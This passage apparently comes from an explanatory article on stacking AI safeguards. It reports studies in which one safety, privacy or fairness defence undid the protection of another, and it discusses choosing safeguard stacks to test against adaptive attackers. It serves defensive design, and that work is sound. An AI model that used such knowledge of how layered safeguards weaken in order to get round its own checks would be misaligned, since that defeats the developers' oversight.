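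Updates to the protected model cause similar problems. *Defenses at Odds* covers 144 cases in which researchers trained a model with one safety, privacy or fairness defence and then with another. In 57 of them, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the protection from the first. In all 12 cases where one form of safety training followed a fairness defence, it undid 19% to 72% of the fairness improvement. The order can matter too. On a small Llama model, a privacy defence reversed 31% of the gain from earlier safety training, but the same two methods did not conflict in the opposite order. Each case is a single training run, so 57 of 144 is not a reliable estimate of how often such conflicts happen.

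These costs are a reason to keep the stack small enough for the developer to retest after every change, but not to make its layers identical. Three judges from one vendor are easier to maintain than a judge and a set of rules, but one update from that vendor could weaken all three at once. Fixed rules change only when the developer edits them, although someone has to keep writing new ones as threats change.

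### Choosing stage by stage or testing everything together

Selecting safeguards stage by stage makes the choice manageable. Ideally, a developer would attack every possible stack, but fifteen defences can form 32,767 sets, even before counting the orders in which they could run. Luo and Han attacked only 33 sets within single stages and then eight combinations across stages, and their experiments still took about 2,200 hours of GPU time.

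The shortcut can miss the best stack. Luo and Han acknowledge that it would be guaranteed to find the best stack only if the stages were independent, and that two sets might work well together even if each looks mediocre alone. Their first filter also used only answer quality, so it could have removed a set that would have stopped an attack nothing else caught.

A reasonable compromise is to use the separate tests to make a shortlist and the joint tests to choose from it. The shortlist should include the best single safeguard at the same false-refusal rate, and a few stacks that rank lower on the separate tests but contain a different kind of layer. If no stack on the list beats the single safeguard against an adaptive attacker, the developer can use that safeguard alone and avoid the extra delay and computation.
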